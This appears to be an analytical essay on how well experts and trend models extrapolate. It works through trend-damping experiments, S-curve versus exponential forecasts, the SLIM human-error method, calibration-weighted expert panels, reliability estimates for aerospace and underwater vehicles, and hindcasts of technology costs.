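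In a third experiment, each participant saw only one series, so there was no average trend to drift towards. The 965 people in the analysis still damped straight and steepening trends and, to a lesser degree, forecast too high for flattening ones, so they must have brought some expectation about trends with them. Forecasts were also slightly higher, by about 2.5 pixels on average, when the graph was labelled as profits rather than losses.

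Harvey and Reimers think this expectation is reasonable because real-world growth usually meets limits. A population that grows in proportion to its size y adds ry individuals per unit of time, where r is a constant, and so grows exponentially. If food or space can support only K individuals, a common model multiplies this growth by (1 − y/K). While y is far below K, this factor is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As y approaches K, the factor falls towards zero and the curve levels off, forming an S shape. Their examples of such growth include tumours, animal populations, energy use and the spread of technologies.

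In forecasting competitions, researchers compare statistical methods on large collections of real data. Damping the trend, so that it gradually flattens, improved forecasts over longer periods in one set of 1,001 series and again in a later set of 3,003. Statistical methods don't rely on intuition, so the improvement must come from the data, in which trends weaken on average after the period measured.

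Experience can change how much people damp trends. In a study by Keren, described by Harvey and Reimers and based on data that Jones also reanalysed, Canadians and Israelis forecast food prices from four years of exponentially rising figures. Both groups forecast too low, but the Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, underestimated by much less. Similarly, researchers in a field that has grown quickly for years may damp its trends less than outsiders do. Whether this makes their forecasts more accurate depends on how fast the field grows afterwards.

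The defence has limits. It does not apply to the Swiss students, who knew the growth rate and had only to work out its consequences. Even the steepest of Harvey and Reimers's curves were much gentler than an exponential, so the experiments do not show how much people would damp one. The forecasting competitions support damping as a default when the forecaster knows nothing special about a series, but an expert might know something relevant, such as a physical limit close by or a reason why the usual limits do not apply.

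### The same forecast on two different curves

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for five years, from 1 to about 32. It might be following the exponential curve 2^t, where t is the number of years, or the S-shaped curve 1000/(1 + 999·2^(−t)), which levels off at 1,000. Up to year 5 the curves differ by at most 3%, so a modest measurement error would hide the difference.

A cautious forecaster looks at the value of 32 and damps the trend, assuming the value will grow by 75% a year from then on instead of doubling.

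| Year | Exponential | S-shaped curve | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 (starting value) |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 172 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 525 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 1,608 |

Two forecasters work from the same data and make no arithmetic mistakes, but the one who keeps doubling predicts twice as much for year 10 as the more cautious one. If the true curve is S-shaped, the cautious forecast is almost exactly right. If growth stays exponential, the higher forecast is right.

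Even when growth follows the S-shaped curve, damping does not make forecasts accurate at every distance. The cautious forecast is too low in year 8 but twice the actual value in year 12, because growth of 75% a year cannot continue indefinitely either. To tell whether this forecaster will be too low or too high, one must know roughly when the curve levels off, as well as that it does.

As with straight-line extrapolation, only someone who knows the true curve can predict the direction of the error. While a trend is still under way, calling a low forecast biased assumes that growth will continue, which is usually the point in dispute.

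*Empiricists vs extrapolators*, an essay from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes this assumption about AI. It attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness" and gives as an example a preprint that cast doubt on METR's forecast. The diagnosis may fit people who never worked out where a steady doubling leads, but it does not fit forecasters such as Ge and colleagues, who weighed S-shaped curves against the exponential. If they are wrong, it is about the shape of the curve, and we cannot tell that in advance from experiments on intuition.

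For milestones, the shape of the curve can matter more than the size of the damping. In the example, the cautious forecaster expects the quantity to reach 500 in year 9.9. The exponential reaches it in year 9.0 and the S-shaped curve in year 10.0, so the forecast is at worst about a year late. For a milestone of 2,000, the forecaster expects year 12.4. That is almost a year and a half too late if growth is exponential, and too early if it follows the S-shaped curve, which never reaches 2,000.

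## When expert estimates match failure records

None of these experiments asked specialists to forecast something from their own work and then waited for the outcome. Reliability engineering comes closer, because its experts estimate how often components, systems and operators fail, and some of those failures are eventually counted.

Engineers seldom need expert opinion to estimate how often a valve fails, because they can divide the number of failures by the number of operations. Human error is harder to count. *SLIM-MAUD* (Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues, 1984), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that operators have reason to keep quiet about mistakes that could get them punished, and that nobody can observe how often an operator misreads a situation. Most existing counts cover simple actions on production lines or in laboratories, which are a poor guide to a control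 room in an emergency. Engineers therefore ask people who know the plant to estimate how often errors occur.

Expert estimates can be checked only where failure records exist, and people tend not to need estimates where they already have records.

### What an expert needs to have seen

Strigini's three conditions for trusting an engineer's intuition (many similar cases, feedback and informative evidence) are hard to meet even for ordinary equipment. Suppose an expert predicts that a new product will run for a year, on average, before it fails. The expert has perhaps seen many products like it and is matching the new one to them by features of its design. It is hard to tell whether those are the right features. Tests can check a one-year average, so little depends on the expert's intuition. Intuition matters most for claims of extreme reliability, which tests cannot settle.

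Feedback is also uninformative when an event can happen only once, like the first achievement of an AI milestone, because a single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Strigini notes that if the available evidence is always weak, even a good apprentice will learn to make only weak predictions.

Strigini thinks experts are probably fairly reliable at finding flaws in a design, since people are good at recognising patterns they have met before, but less reliable at guessing the probability of a rare event. He suggests checking whether a particular expert has usually been right, over enough cases for the record to be meaningful. Without such a record, one can ask the expert to explain how they used the evidence, so that others can check the reasoning.

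The conditions usually hold better for interpolation than for extrapolation, but they aren't defined by that distinction. For example, an engineer can have pump records at 20 and 80 °C without ever having learned whether any earlier estimate for 60 °C was right.

### Estimating between two known tasks

The Success Likelihood Index Method, or SLIM, makes the use of reference points explicit. It converts experts' opinions about working conditions into the probability that an operator will make an error:

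1. The experts choose the factors that most affect success. In an example by Embrey and colleagues, these are the information on the control panel, training, the time available and the written procedures.
2. They weight the factors by importance, here 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10.
3. They rate the task on each factor, from 0 for very bad conditions to 100 for very good ones.
4. They multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results. With a rating of 60 for information and 40 for everything else, the index is 30 + 10 + 6 + 4 = 50.
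5. They convert the index with the equation log(error probability) = a·index + b. At least two tasks of known probability, the anchors, fix a and b.

(Embrey and colleagues first state the equation for the probability of success, but they test it on the probability of error.)

Suppose one anchor has an index of 20 and an error probability of 0.1, and the other an index of 80 and a probability of 0.001. With logarithms to base 10, a is −1/30 and b is −1/3. A task with an index of 50 then has an error probability of 0.01.

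Suppose the second anchor's true probability is 0.003, three times the assumed value. The estimate at index I is then too low by a factor of 3^((I − 20)/60).

| Index | Estimate with the wrong anchor | Estimate with the right anchor | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.00022 | 0.00093 | 4.3 |

Between the anchors, the error stays below that of the bad anchor. Beyond it, the error keeps growing.

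If both anchors are wrong, the error at index I is (1 − t)e₁ + te₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the logarithms of the two anchors and t = (I − 20)/60. At index 50 this is the average of the two errors, but at index 100 the weights are −1/3 and 4/3. If the two errors are independent and typically of the same size, the resulting error is typically about 0.7 times that size at index 50 and 1.4 times at index 100.

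Even when the straight line is correct, extrapolation roughly doubles the typical error in the logarithm. It does not bias the estimate up or down, because an anchor is as likely to be too high as too low. If both anchors are too low by the same factor, every estimate inside and outside the range is too low by that factor, so a shared bias is no reason to treat extrapolation differently.

For rare events there may be no tasks of known probability. In that case, Embrey and colleagues ask the experts to imagine the worst and best conditions that could credibly occur in the plant and to guess the error probability for each. These guesses become the anchors at 0 and 100, so every estimate falls between two values that are themselves guesses. Embrey and colleagues defend the procedure by noting that some experienced judges, such as weather forecasters, are well calibrated. They concede that the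 probabilities of rare events are likely to be far more extreme than those that forecasters deal with.

### A test on eighteen tasks

Embrey and colleagues tested SLIM on tasks with recorded error rates. Eight judges, including four reliability analysts and two operators, rated 21 tasks on six factors. When the researchers weighted the factors by the judges' own opinions of their importance, the resulting index had little relation to the recorded rates. With equal weights, its correlation with the logarithm of the error rate was −0.60. The researchers then dropped three tasks, citing the judges' comments and the information in the task descriptions, and the correlation reached −0.71.

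At that level, the index accounts for half of the variation in the logarithms. A line fitted to the 18 tasks put 12 of the estimates within a factor of about three of the recorded rate and 14 within a factor of ten. Embrey and colleagues call this reasonably promising, given how inexperienced the judges were. But they tested the line on the same tasks they used to fit it, and they chose equal weights and the 18 tasks after seeing weaker results. For one task, the line gives an impossible error probability, slightly above 1.

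They also tried SLIM with only two anchors, the tasks with the highest and lowest recorded rates. All the other tasks lay between them, so this was interpolation. The estimates had only a low, non-significant correlation with the records. The published figures imply that 14 of the 16 estimates were too low, typically by a factor of about nine.

The rarest error, which happened about once in 20,000 attempts, caused the trouble. The judges' ratings had suggested a much higher rate, so this anchor lay far from the line that fit the other tasks and pulled the estimates down. Embrey and colleagues do not know the counts behind its recorded rate. Without this task, the correlation weakens from −0.71 to about −0.56.

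The same task allows a small test of extrapolation because it lies outside the range of the other 17 on both the index and the recorded rate. A line fitted to those 17 and extended to this task predicts one error in about 190 attempts, roughly a hundred times the recorded rate. The errors inside the range are thus large and one-sided, and the error outside it is even larger and in the opposite direction.

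All of this depends on a single doubtful record, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. The judges also supplied only ratings. The researchers chose the straight line and the anchors, and either choice may have caused the error. Still, reference points on both sides of a value clearly did not guarantee a good estimate.

### Weighting experts by their record

Structured elicitation means collecting expert judgements by fixed rules that others can inspect. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, review 45 panels that used one such set of rules. In total, 521 experts made 67,001 judgements on subjects including nuclear plants, dams, volcanoes, aerospace and banking. Nearly all the panels also answered seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analysts know or later learn.

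For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the actual shares sᵢ. For N seed questions, Cooke and Goossens calculate

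2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and use a chi-square distribution to find how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to get a value at least this large. That probability is the calibration score.

On 20 seed questions, an expert scores about 0.62 if two true values fall below the expert's 90% intervals, eight fall in each of the two parts inside them, and two fall above. If another expert has five true values in each of these four positions, the 90% intervals contain only half of the true values. That expert scores about 0.00014, lower by a factor of more than 4,000.

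Each expert's weight in the panel's combined answer is their calibration score multiplied by a second score that is higher for narrower intervals. Experts below a chosen level of calibration get no weight. Calibration scores vary much more than the second scores, so they largely determine the weights.

Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, combined this method with a round of group discussion for the Australian Department of Defence. The department wanted to know how many aircraft of a certain type it would lose. It had never flown them, but a foreign air force had. The researchers therefore asked experts how many aircraft Australia would lose if that air force lost a given number because of, for example, inexperienced crews. Twenty experts answered 17 such questions and a further set with known answers. Eleven had seen or known some of the sources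 for the second set, so the researchers could score only the other nine, on 14 questions.

The average expert was badly overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true value for only 5 of the 14 questions (36%). When Hemming and colleagues simply averaged the nine experts' probability distributions, the combined intervals contained the true value for 13 of the 14.

Averaging works partly by widening the intervals. If one expert says 10 to 20 and another says 30 to 40, the average of their distributions stretches from about 10 to about 40. In the Australian study, the combined intervals were about twice as wide as a typical expert's. They were less precise, but the experts' own precision was largely unjustified. Discussion also helped individual experts. In the second round, the intervals given by eight of the nine contained more of the true values, typically two or three more.

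Weighting the experts by performance narrowed the combined intervals, which still contained 13 of the 14 true values. However, the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, and after the discussion two of the four weighting schemes scored worse than the simple average. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who did well, though nine people are too few to rule out a connection.

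Overconfidence is not the one-sided error that the second premise requires, because the true value can fall above or below an interval that is too narrow. Someone who knew the Australian experts were overconfident could widen their intervals, but would not know whether to move them up or down.

### When the known answers are the wrong test

All but two of the seed questions in the Australian study concerned past events, and nobody can check the 17 answers that the department wanted. This is usual in studies of expert judgement. Cooke and Goossens hold that a problem suits expert judgement only if the quantity cannot be measured in practice but related measurements exist. One example is the toxicity for humans of a substance that researchers have tested on other species. The seed questions come from the related measurements.

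Suppose two engineers answer seed questions about pumps running between 20 and 80 °C. The first is well calibrated. The second gives intervals that are too narrow, but knows that the lubricant breaks down at 100 °C. For a question about 120 °C, performance weighting could give nearly all the weight to the first engineer, even though the second knows the relevant fact. The laboratory results on learned functions make this plausible, since people who did equally well inside the trained range extrapolated in quite different ways.

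Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, report Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's objection that seed questions mainly test skill at expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows little but is aware of it can outscore an overconfident specialist whose estimates are closer to the truth. Bolger and Rowe see no reason for this advantage to carry over to the real question. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why the advantage would not carry over.

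Both are partly right. An expert who is overconfident about familiar cases is unlikely to become more careful about unfamiliar ones, so a bad score is a useful warning. A good score is weaker evidence, because an expert can accurately judge their uncertainty about pumps at ordinary temperatures without knowing that their model breaks down at higher ones. Cooke and Goossens leave it to whoever commissions a study to judge whether the seed questions are relevant to the target. They also report that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field, so calibration on one kind of question does not always carry over to another.

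Better seed questions would help. Hemming and colleagues repeat the advice to prefer seed questions that ask for predictions over ones about the past, because predictions more closely resemble the target question. Analysts could also choose cases beyond those the experts have seen, such as a pump test at 95 °C with unpublished results. This would test extrapolation, but only a short way beyond the experts' experience.

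### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center reports in *A Method and Model to Predict Initial Failure Rates* that actual failure rates are often ten or more times higher than early estimates. He cites a study of military avionics that found they could be 7 to 20 times higher. These findings contradict the claim that aerospace experts overstate failure rates. If that claim held generally, it would supply the consistent direction of error needed to correct expert estimates.

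Engineers traditionally estimate a system's failure rate by adding up the rates of its components. But in the electronic systems that Jones describes, failing components cause only 22% of failures. The rest come from manufacturing errors, software, bad design, wear, outside stress, poor management and faults that nobody can reproduce. So even with perfect component data, the sum would be too low by a factor of about 4.5.

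Jones thinks the fundamental cause is over-optimism. He argues that if poor methods and missing data were the whole explanation, some estimates would be too pessimistic, which rarely happens. But leaving out causes of failure can only make the total smaller, so an engineer with no optimism who used the same method would err in the same direction. Under either explanation, the direction of the error has little to do with how different the new system is from known ones.

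In his most striking example, a contractor had found that solid-fuel rocket boosters failed about once in 40 uses. NASA relied on engineering judgement instead of this record and put the risk for the space shuttle's boosters at one failure in 1,000 uses, or as low as one in 10,000. Its internal analysis gave 1 in 100,000 for the kind of booster failure that later destroyed the shuttle Challenger. After that accident, analysts put the chance of a fatal accident at about 1 in 100.

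NASA had a reference point but set it aside. This may not have been an ordinary error of judgement, because Air Force reviewers suspected that the project's sponsor had dictated the risk levels. People may publish a low failure rate, like a low budget, to help get a project approved.

How optimistic an estimate looks also depends on when the record begins, because early testing exposes faults that engineers then correct. In one of Jones's illustrations, the failure rate is 0.9/√t + 0.1 until corrections stop at time 50, and constant afterwards. An engineer who predicted the long-run minimum of 0.1 would be too low by a factor of 10 at time 1, but only by a factor of 2.3 from time 50 onwards. Jones suggests multiplying best-case estimates by 10 or 20 as a first step, but doing so here would greatly overestimate the failure rate after time 50.

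*On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) compares optimists and pessimists directly, using estimates for the Nereid-UI, a vehicle designed to work beneath ice. In 2012, before the vehicle had any operating record, five experts estimated the probability of each of 113 possible failures. Brito and Chang divided the estimates for each failure into a lower group, which they called optimists, and a higher group, which they called pessimists. Because they grouped the estimates separately for each failure, the same expert could be a pessimist about the thrusters and an optimist about the depth sensor.

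For a 20-hour transit under ice, the optimists' median estimates implied a 55% chance of losing the vehicle and the pessimists' a 91% chance. No mission lasted longer than 12 hours, so Brito and Chang converted these figures to five-hour risks by assuming a constant hazard rate. Under that assumption, the chance of surviving five hours is the fourth root of the chance of surviving 20, which gives a risk of loss of 18% for the optimists and 45% for the pessimists. After 16 missions between 2014 and 2016, the observed risk differed significantly from the optimists' figure but not from the pessimists'.

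The result depends partly on what counts as a loss. The vehicle must have come back from each of its first 15 missions, because it went on another after each one. Those missions lasted about 50 hours in total. The chance of getting through 50 hours without a loss is about 0.3% at the pessimists' rate and about 14% at the optimists' rate. Brito and Chang's observed risk presumably counts failures short of losing the vehicle. If "loss" is taken literally, the optimists did better, although even they expected more losses than there were. Several missions were also brief trials of launching and recovering the vehicle, which are hardly comparable to a transit under ice.

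The experts' estimates here differ from one another by more than any bias that could be detected from the missions. Whether the experts were too optimistic depends on which estimates one uses and what one counts as a failure.

Repairs raise the same problem of missing feedback. *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments in Assessing the Impact of Risk* (Brito and Dawson, 2020) examines experts' estimates of how likely each repair to another underwater vehicle was to eliminate a fault. Using these estimates to allow for the repairs reduced the calculated risk of loss on a 336 km Arctic mission by 24%. When Brito and Dawson compared the estimates with what happened on later missions, they found that the estimates alone could not be used as the probability that a fault would not recur. A useful prediction also needed the repair effort in person-months. The experts had either overlooked an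 informative cue or given it the wrong weight.

### Do the records show a contrast?

Rae and Alexander doubt that expert estimates of major accident risks deserve special trust. They suggest that an expert's advantage could come from private information, an understanding of causes, or a general talent for forecasting. Private information and talent help when past data help predict the future. An understanding of causes helps in new situations if the causes are well understood. Major accidents provide few data and their causes are often obscure, so all three advantages are at their weakest.

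Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing only for well-understood, local causes. That would include an engineer's calculation of whether a bridge will bear a load, but not an engineer's estimate of the yearly risk of a disaster at a new plant. There is little direct evidence. They cite a review by Rowe and George Wright of eight studies that compared experts with laypeople, none of which measured who was closer to the truth.

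One reply is that a lack of evidence that expert estimates are accurate is not evidence that they are wrong, much less that they are wrong in a known direction. Rae and Alexander support their case by noting that experts often disagree, so they cannot all be right. But a group can disagree and still be right on average, as the nine Australian experts were on most of their questions.

Another reply to Rae and Alexander draws on their own account of causes. Someone who understands why a component fails may predict its behaviour far beyond the measured range, while someone with extensive records but no theory may do badly just outside it. Distance from the data would then matter less than whether the same mechanism still applies. Rae and Alexander say that every real risk estimate based on expert judgement goes beyond the available data. If so, all these estimates are extrapolations, and the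 experts' understanding of causes has to separate the good ones from the bad.

None of these studies compares the same experts on the same quantity inside and outside the range they knew. The Australian experts were overconfident on questions with known answers, but nobody can score their answers to the others. The early failure estimates that Jones criticises are biased in one direction, for reasons that would also apply to a familiar system. There are no comparable estimates for an established vehicle to set against those for the Nereid-UI. The records show that accuracy varies a great deal and that individual experts tend to be overconfident, but not that accuracy falls at the edge of the observed range.

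Any drop in accuracy on rare failures could come from a lack of feedback rather than from extrapolation, because these failures lie outside most experts' experience and are also the ones on which experts get the least feedback. The remedy depends on the cause. A forecaster who lacks feedback can improve with practice on similar questions, but one who is extending the wrong curve needs a better theory of what lies beyond the data.

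## Experts and trend models in forecasts of technology costs

Experts and simple statistical models can forecast the same technology cost, and a few years later anyone can check which came closer. Failure records do not allow this comparison. When a technology keeps getting cheaper, a forecast of its future cost is usually an extrapolation, because it predicts a cost lower than any yet seen.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert and model-based forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. The expert forecasts came from structured elicitations. Each of the four models extrapolated either the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, or Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production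 doubles. The two laws agree as long as cumulative production grows exponentially, because if it grows as e^(gt) and cost is proportional to production^(−w), then cost falls as e^(−wgt).

Experts and trend models both gave ranges meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, and the models' ranges contained it much more often. According to a summary by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre, titled *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' median forecasts were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead.

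The models had one advantage over the experts, who made their forecasts before the outcome. The researchers ran the models afterwards, when they could already know which kinds of curve had worked well for technology costs.

Experts and models both mostly underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both methods were higher than the actual cost. If each cost were equally likely to come out above or below its forecast, there would be about an 11% chance of at least five coming out below. The evidence of a systematic error is weaker than even that figure suggests, because the six technologies belong to one sector and the comparison uses a single year. Meng and colleagues think that widespread policies and social and market forces changed the whole sector. Such a change would affect model forecasts as much as expert ones, so we can learn little from the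 shared error about how experts think.

### What the wind experts missed

The best-documented miss comes from a 2015 survey in which wind specialists forecast the levelised cost of electricity from wind, which is the cost of building and running a plant spread over the electricity it produces. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, compared the forecasts with actual costs. Between 2014 and 2019, onshore costs fell by 28–36% and offshore costs by 28–49%, depending on the estimate. Both falls were far greater than the median expert had expected even in the low-cost case, which was meant to leave only a 10% chance of lower costs.

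Part of the gap came from low interest rates and cheap steel, which respondents had been told to ignore. For onshore wind, allowing for these narrows the gap by perhaps 5% of the total cost. The experts also underestimated how fast turbines would grow, although they had named turbine size as the main driver of lower costs. They expected a typical European offshore turbine to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030. Linear growth would have reached 5.8 megawatts by 2019, but the actual figure was 7.0.

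A trend model would have done no better than the experts at forecasting wind costs. Onshore costs fell by 35–46% for each doubling of cumulative capacity, two to four times the long-term rate, so Wiser and colleagues calculate that extending the historical rate would have missed by as much as the median expert did. For offshore wind, some studies had found rising costs between 2000 and 2014, and a model fitted to that record would probably have forecast a further rise. The experts correctly expected offshore costs to fall, although they misjudged how fast.

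The more accurate of the 2015 experts tended to forecast lower costs and give wider ranges, and for onshore wind they more often had broad knowledge of whole systems or several regions. Optimists almost automatically look best after costs have fallen sharply, so only the wider ranges and broader knowledge might help to identify good forecasters in advance.

Later work suggests that the pessimism has lasted. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies in which many projections are still too high, especially for solar panels and batteries. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, says energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. One possible reason is fear of ridicule. Gambhir, a researcher interviewed for Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, says experts risk ridicule if they forecast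 an 80% fall in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. If so, their published forecasts may be more cautious than their own beliefs.

Energy experts have been too pessimistic about the cost of wind power but too optimistic about the cost of nuclear power. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites evidence that US forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Trend damping could explain both errors, since wind costs fell and nuclear costs rose by more than forecast, but it does not fit offshore wind, where the experts expected the earlier trend to reverse. Someone who knew only that a cost forecast came from energy experts would not know whether to raise or lower it.

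### A random walk with a trend

Most of these comparisons involve a handful of technologies. To measure how far simple extrapolation goes wrong in general, Farmer and Lafond used cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. A drift of −0.10 means that cost falls by about 10% a year. Shocks last, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher level. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms instead means assuming that cost will return to the line.

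To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- The coming years bring τ new shocks. Each has variance K², so together they have variance τK².
- The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so it has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any error in it by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m.

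The first error comes from future shocks and the second from past ones. If the shocks are independent, the variances add up to

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The two terms are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Most of the uncertainty is about what will happen if the forecast is shorter than the record, and about what the trend was if it is longer. Uncertainty about the trend makes up τ/(m + τ) of the total. The table shows this for a ten-year record and K = 0.15, the value for solar panels.

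| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks (in K²) | Variance from the estimated trend (in K²) | Typical error in cost, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 40 | 160 | 8.3 |

The typical error in the logarithm of cost grows with the square root of τ while new shocks dominate, and almost in proportion to τ once error in the estimated trend dominates. When a forecast is three times as long as its record, error in the estimated trend accounts for three-quarters of the forecast's error variance, even if the true trend never changes. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same short record. Relative to that estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for a record of five yearly changes.

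### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. For each past year, they made forecasts using only the data available by then and compared them with the later record. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes, for up to 20 years ahead.

The squared errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large, probably because shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this correlation and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. Estimates from the individual records average only about 0.25, so the parameter may also be correcting for other faults in the model. The hindcasts are a better test of how errors grow with distance than of their overall size.

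In 2013, solar panel costs had a drift of −0.10 and a record of 33 yearly changes. Allowing for the correlation, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. The same calculation gives about 1% if the correlation is left out.

For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, the errors were not significantly biased in either direction. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this. In the energy comparison for 2019, however, progress was faster than forecast. So even without human psychology, the same kind of model can err in different directions depending on the sector and the period.

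Researchers do not agree on the best model. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six cost laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, though Farmer and Lafond describe Wright's law as roughly tied with Moore's. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and report that no method is generally accepted as best. The choice of model can matter even when the assumed learning rate is the same. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that projections for equipment that makes hydrogen from water differ materially depending on, for example, whether experience in one region or with one variant lowers costs in other regions or for other variants.

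### Scoring old forecasts

*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) summarises retrospective reviews of expert forecasts of cost and performance. Many of the forecasts were inaccurate, and outcomes fell outside the stated ranges too often. The Australian aircraft experts showed the same overconfidence, and in neither case does it imply that forecasts were generally too high or too low.

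Any score depends on decisions that the original forecasters did not make. The wind survey asked about a typical project, but published estimates of the actual fall in offshore costs run from 28% to 49%, so the score depends on which estimate is used. The 2015 survey also gave respondents a cost for 2014 as a starting point, which may have pulled their answers towards it. Wiser and colleagues required each expert in the 2020 survey to supply their own. Price series can also understate progress when products improve, as with televisions, which do far more at the end of a series than at the beginning.

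A large number of forecasts can also give a false impression of certainty. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 hindcasts cover only 53 technologies, and forecasts made in neighbouring years share most of their data. To account for this, they simulated thousands of data sets with the same overlaps and compared the real forecast errors with the simulated ones. Studies of a few energy technologies can't correct for the problem this way, because one change in policy or interest rates can push every outcome in the same direction.

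### Technologies that stopped improving

One objection is that successful technologies are over-represented. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, including the years they went on to forecast, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen.

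Selecting technologies with a significant fall in cost probably excludes some for which the forecasts would have been too optimistic. If a technology improves for six years and then stalls, the forecast cost will be too low, and such technologies are the most likely to fail the test for a significant fall. Including them would probably strengthen the tendency for progress to be slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis with random halves of the 53 technologies and got similar results, but this only shows that no small group of successes accounts for the result, and doesn't show how the excluded technologies would affect it.

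### From costs to events

Another objection is that cost changes continuously, whereas a milestone either has happened or has not. The random-walk model partly addresses this, because a cost forecast implies a probability of passing any given level. Farmer and Lafond consider a rival to solar panels that costs a third as much in 2013 and does not improve on average. At a drift of −0.10, solar catches up after (ln 3)/0.10, or about 11 years. The range of possible dates is wide even though the trend is reasonably precise. If the rival's price never moves at all, solar has a 10% chance under the model of being cheaper after 5 years, 50% after 11 and 78% after 20.

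Faster progress does not narrow that range by much. Across the 53 technologies, K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so technologies that improve faster are also more erratic. Dividing an error in cost by the drift converts it into an error in time. For a forecast ten years ahead from a ten-year record, the formula without correlated shocks gives a typical error of about 4.3 years at a drift of −0.10 and 3.6 years at −0.50.

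These forecasts all require a level on a measured scale. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) forecasts events more directly, by estimating the chance that the best performance on a given capability will advance in a given year. Its test covers 2005 to 2023, with 2,393 predictions per model. A model with four predictors drawn from the history of the best performance ranked the cases better in most years than one that also used twenty indicators of the products on the market. Adding those indicators also made the higher probabilities overconfident. The forecasts cover only further advances on capabilities that already have a history, so they do not show how well anyone can forecast the first appearance of a new kind of capability.

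### When the trend changes

Models that extend a trend fail when the trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond reply that their records contain several clear breaks, so the measured errors already include their effects. This answers the objection for the average of many technologies, but it is little help to someone forecasting a single technology, who needs to know whether that particular trend is about to change. For example, *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of space launches began to fall faster with experience around 2010, and a forecast fitted to the earlier record would have overestimated later costs.

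The decline in a technology's total cost can also slow while each component of that cost keeps to its own trend. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) split costs into components. For solar power, the cost of panels and the remaining construction costs have each fallen by about 12% a year. For wind power, turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other construction costs have not fallen. If these trends continue, wind power will cost 43 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050 and approach a floor of about 35 dollars. Only the 8 dollars above the floor will still be falling by 4% a year, so the total will fall by only about 0.7% a year.

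Solar costs have no such floor in this model and fall to about 8 dollars in 2050 under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, they fall to 12 to 15 dollars in plausible scenarios, because production cannot keep growing at its present rate. If it did, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036. Past data can't show which law is right, because the two have given matching predictions so far.

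Experts know about a technology's components and limits, which a fitted trend doesn't take into account. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024 to use this knowledge. Experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising, but they don't forecast costs. The researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen with experience. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83–100%.

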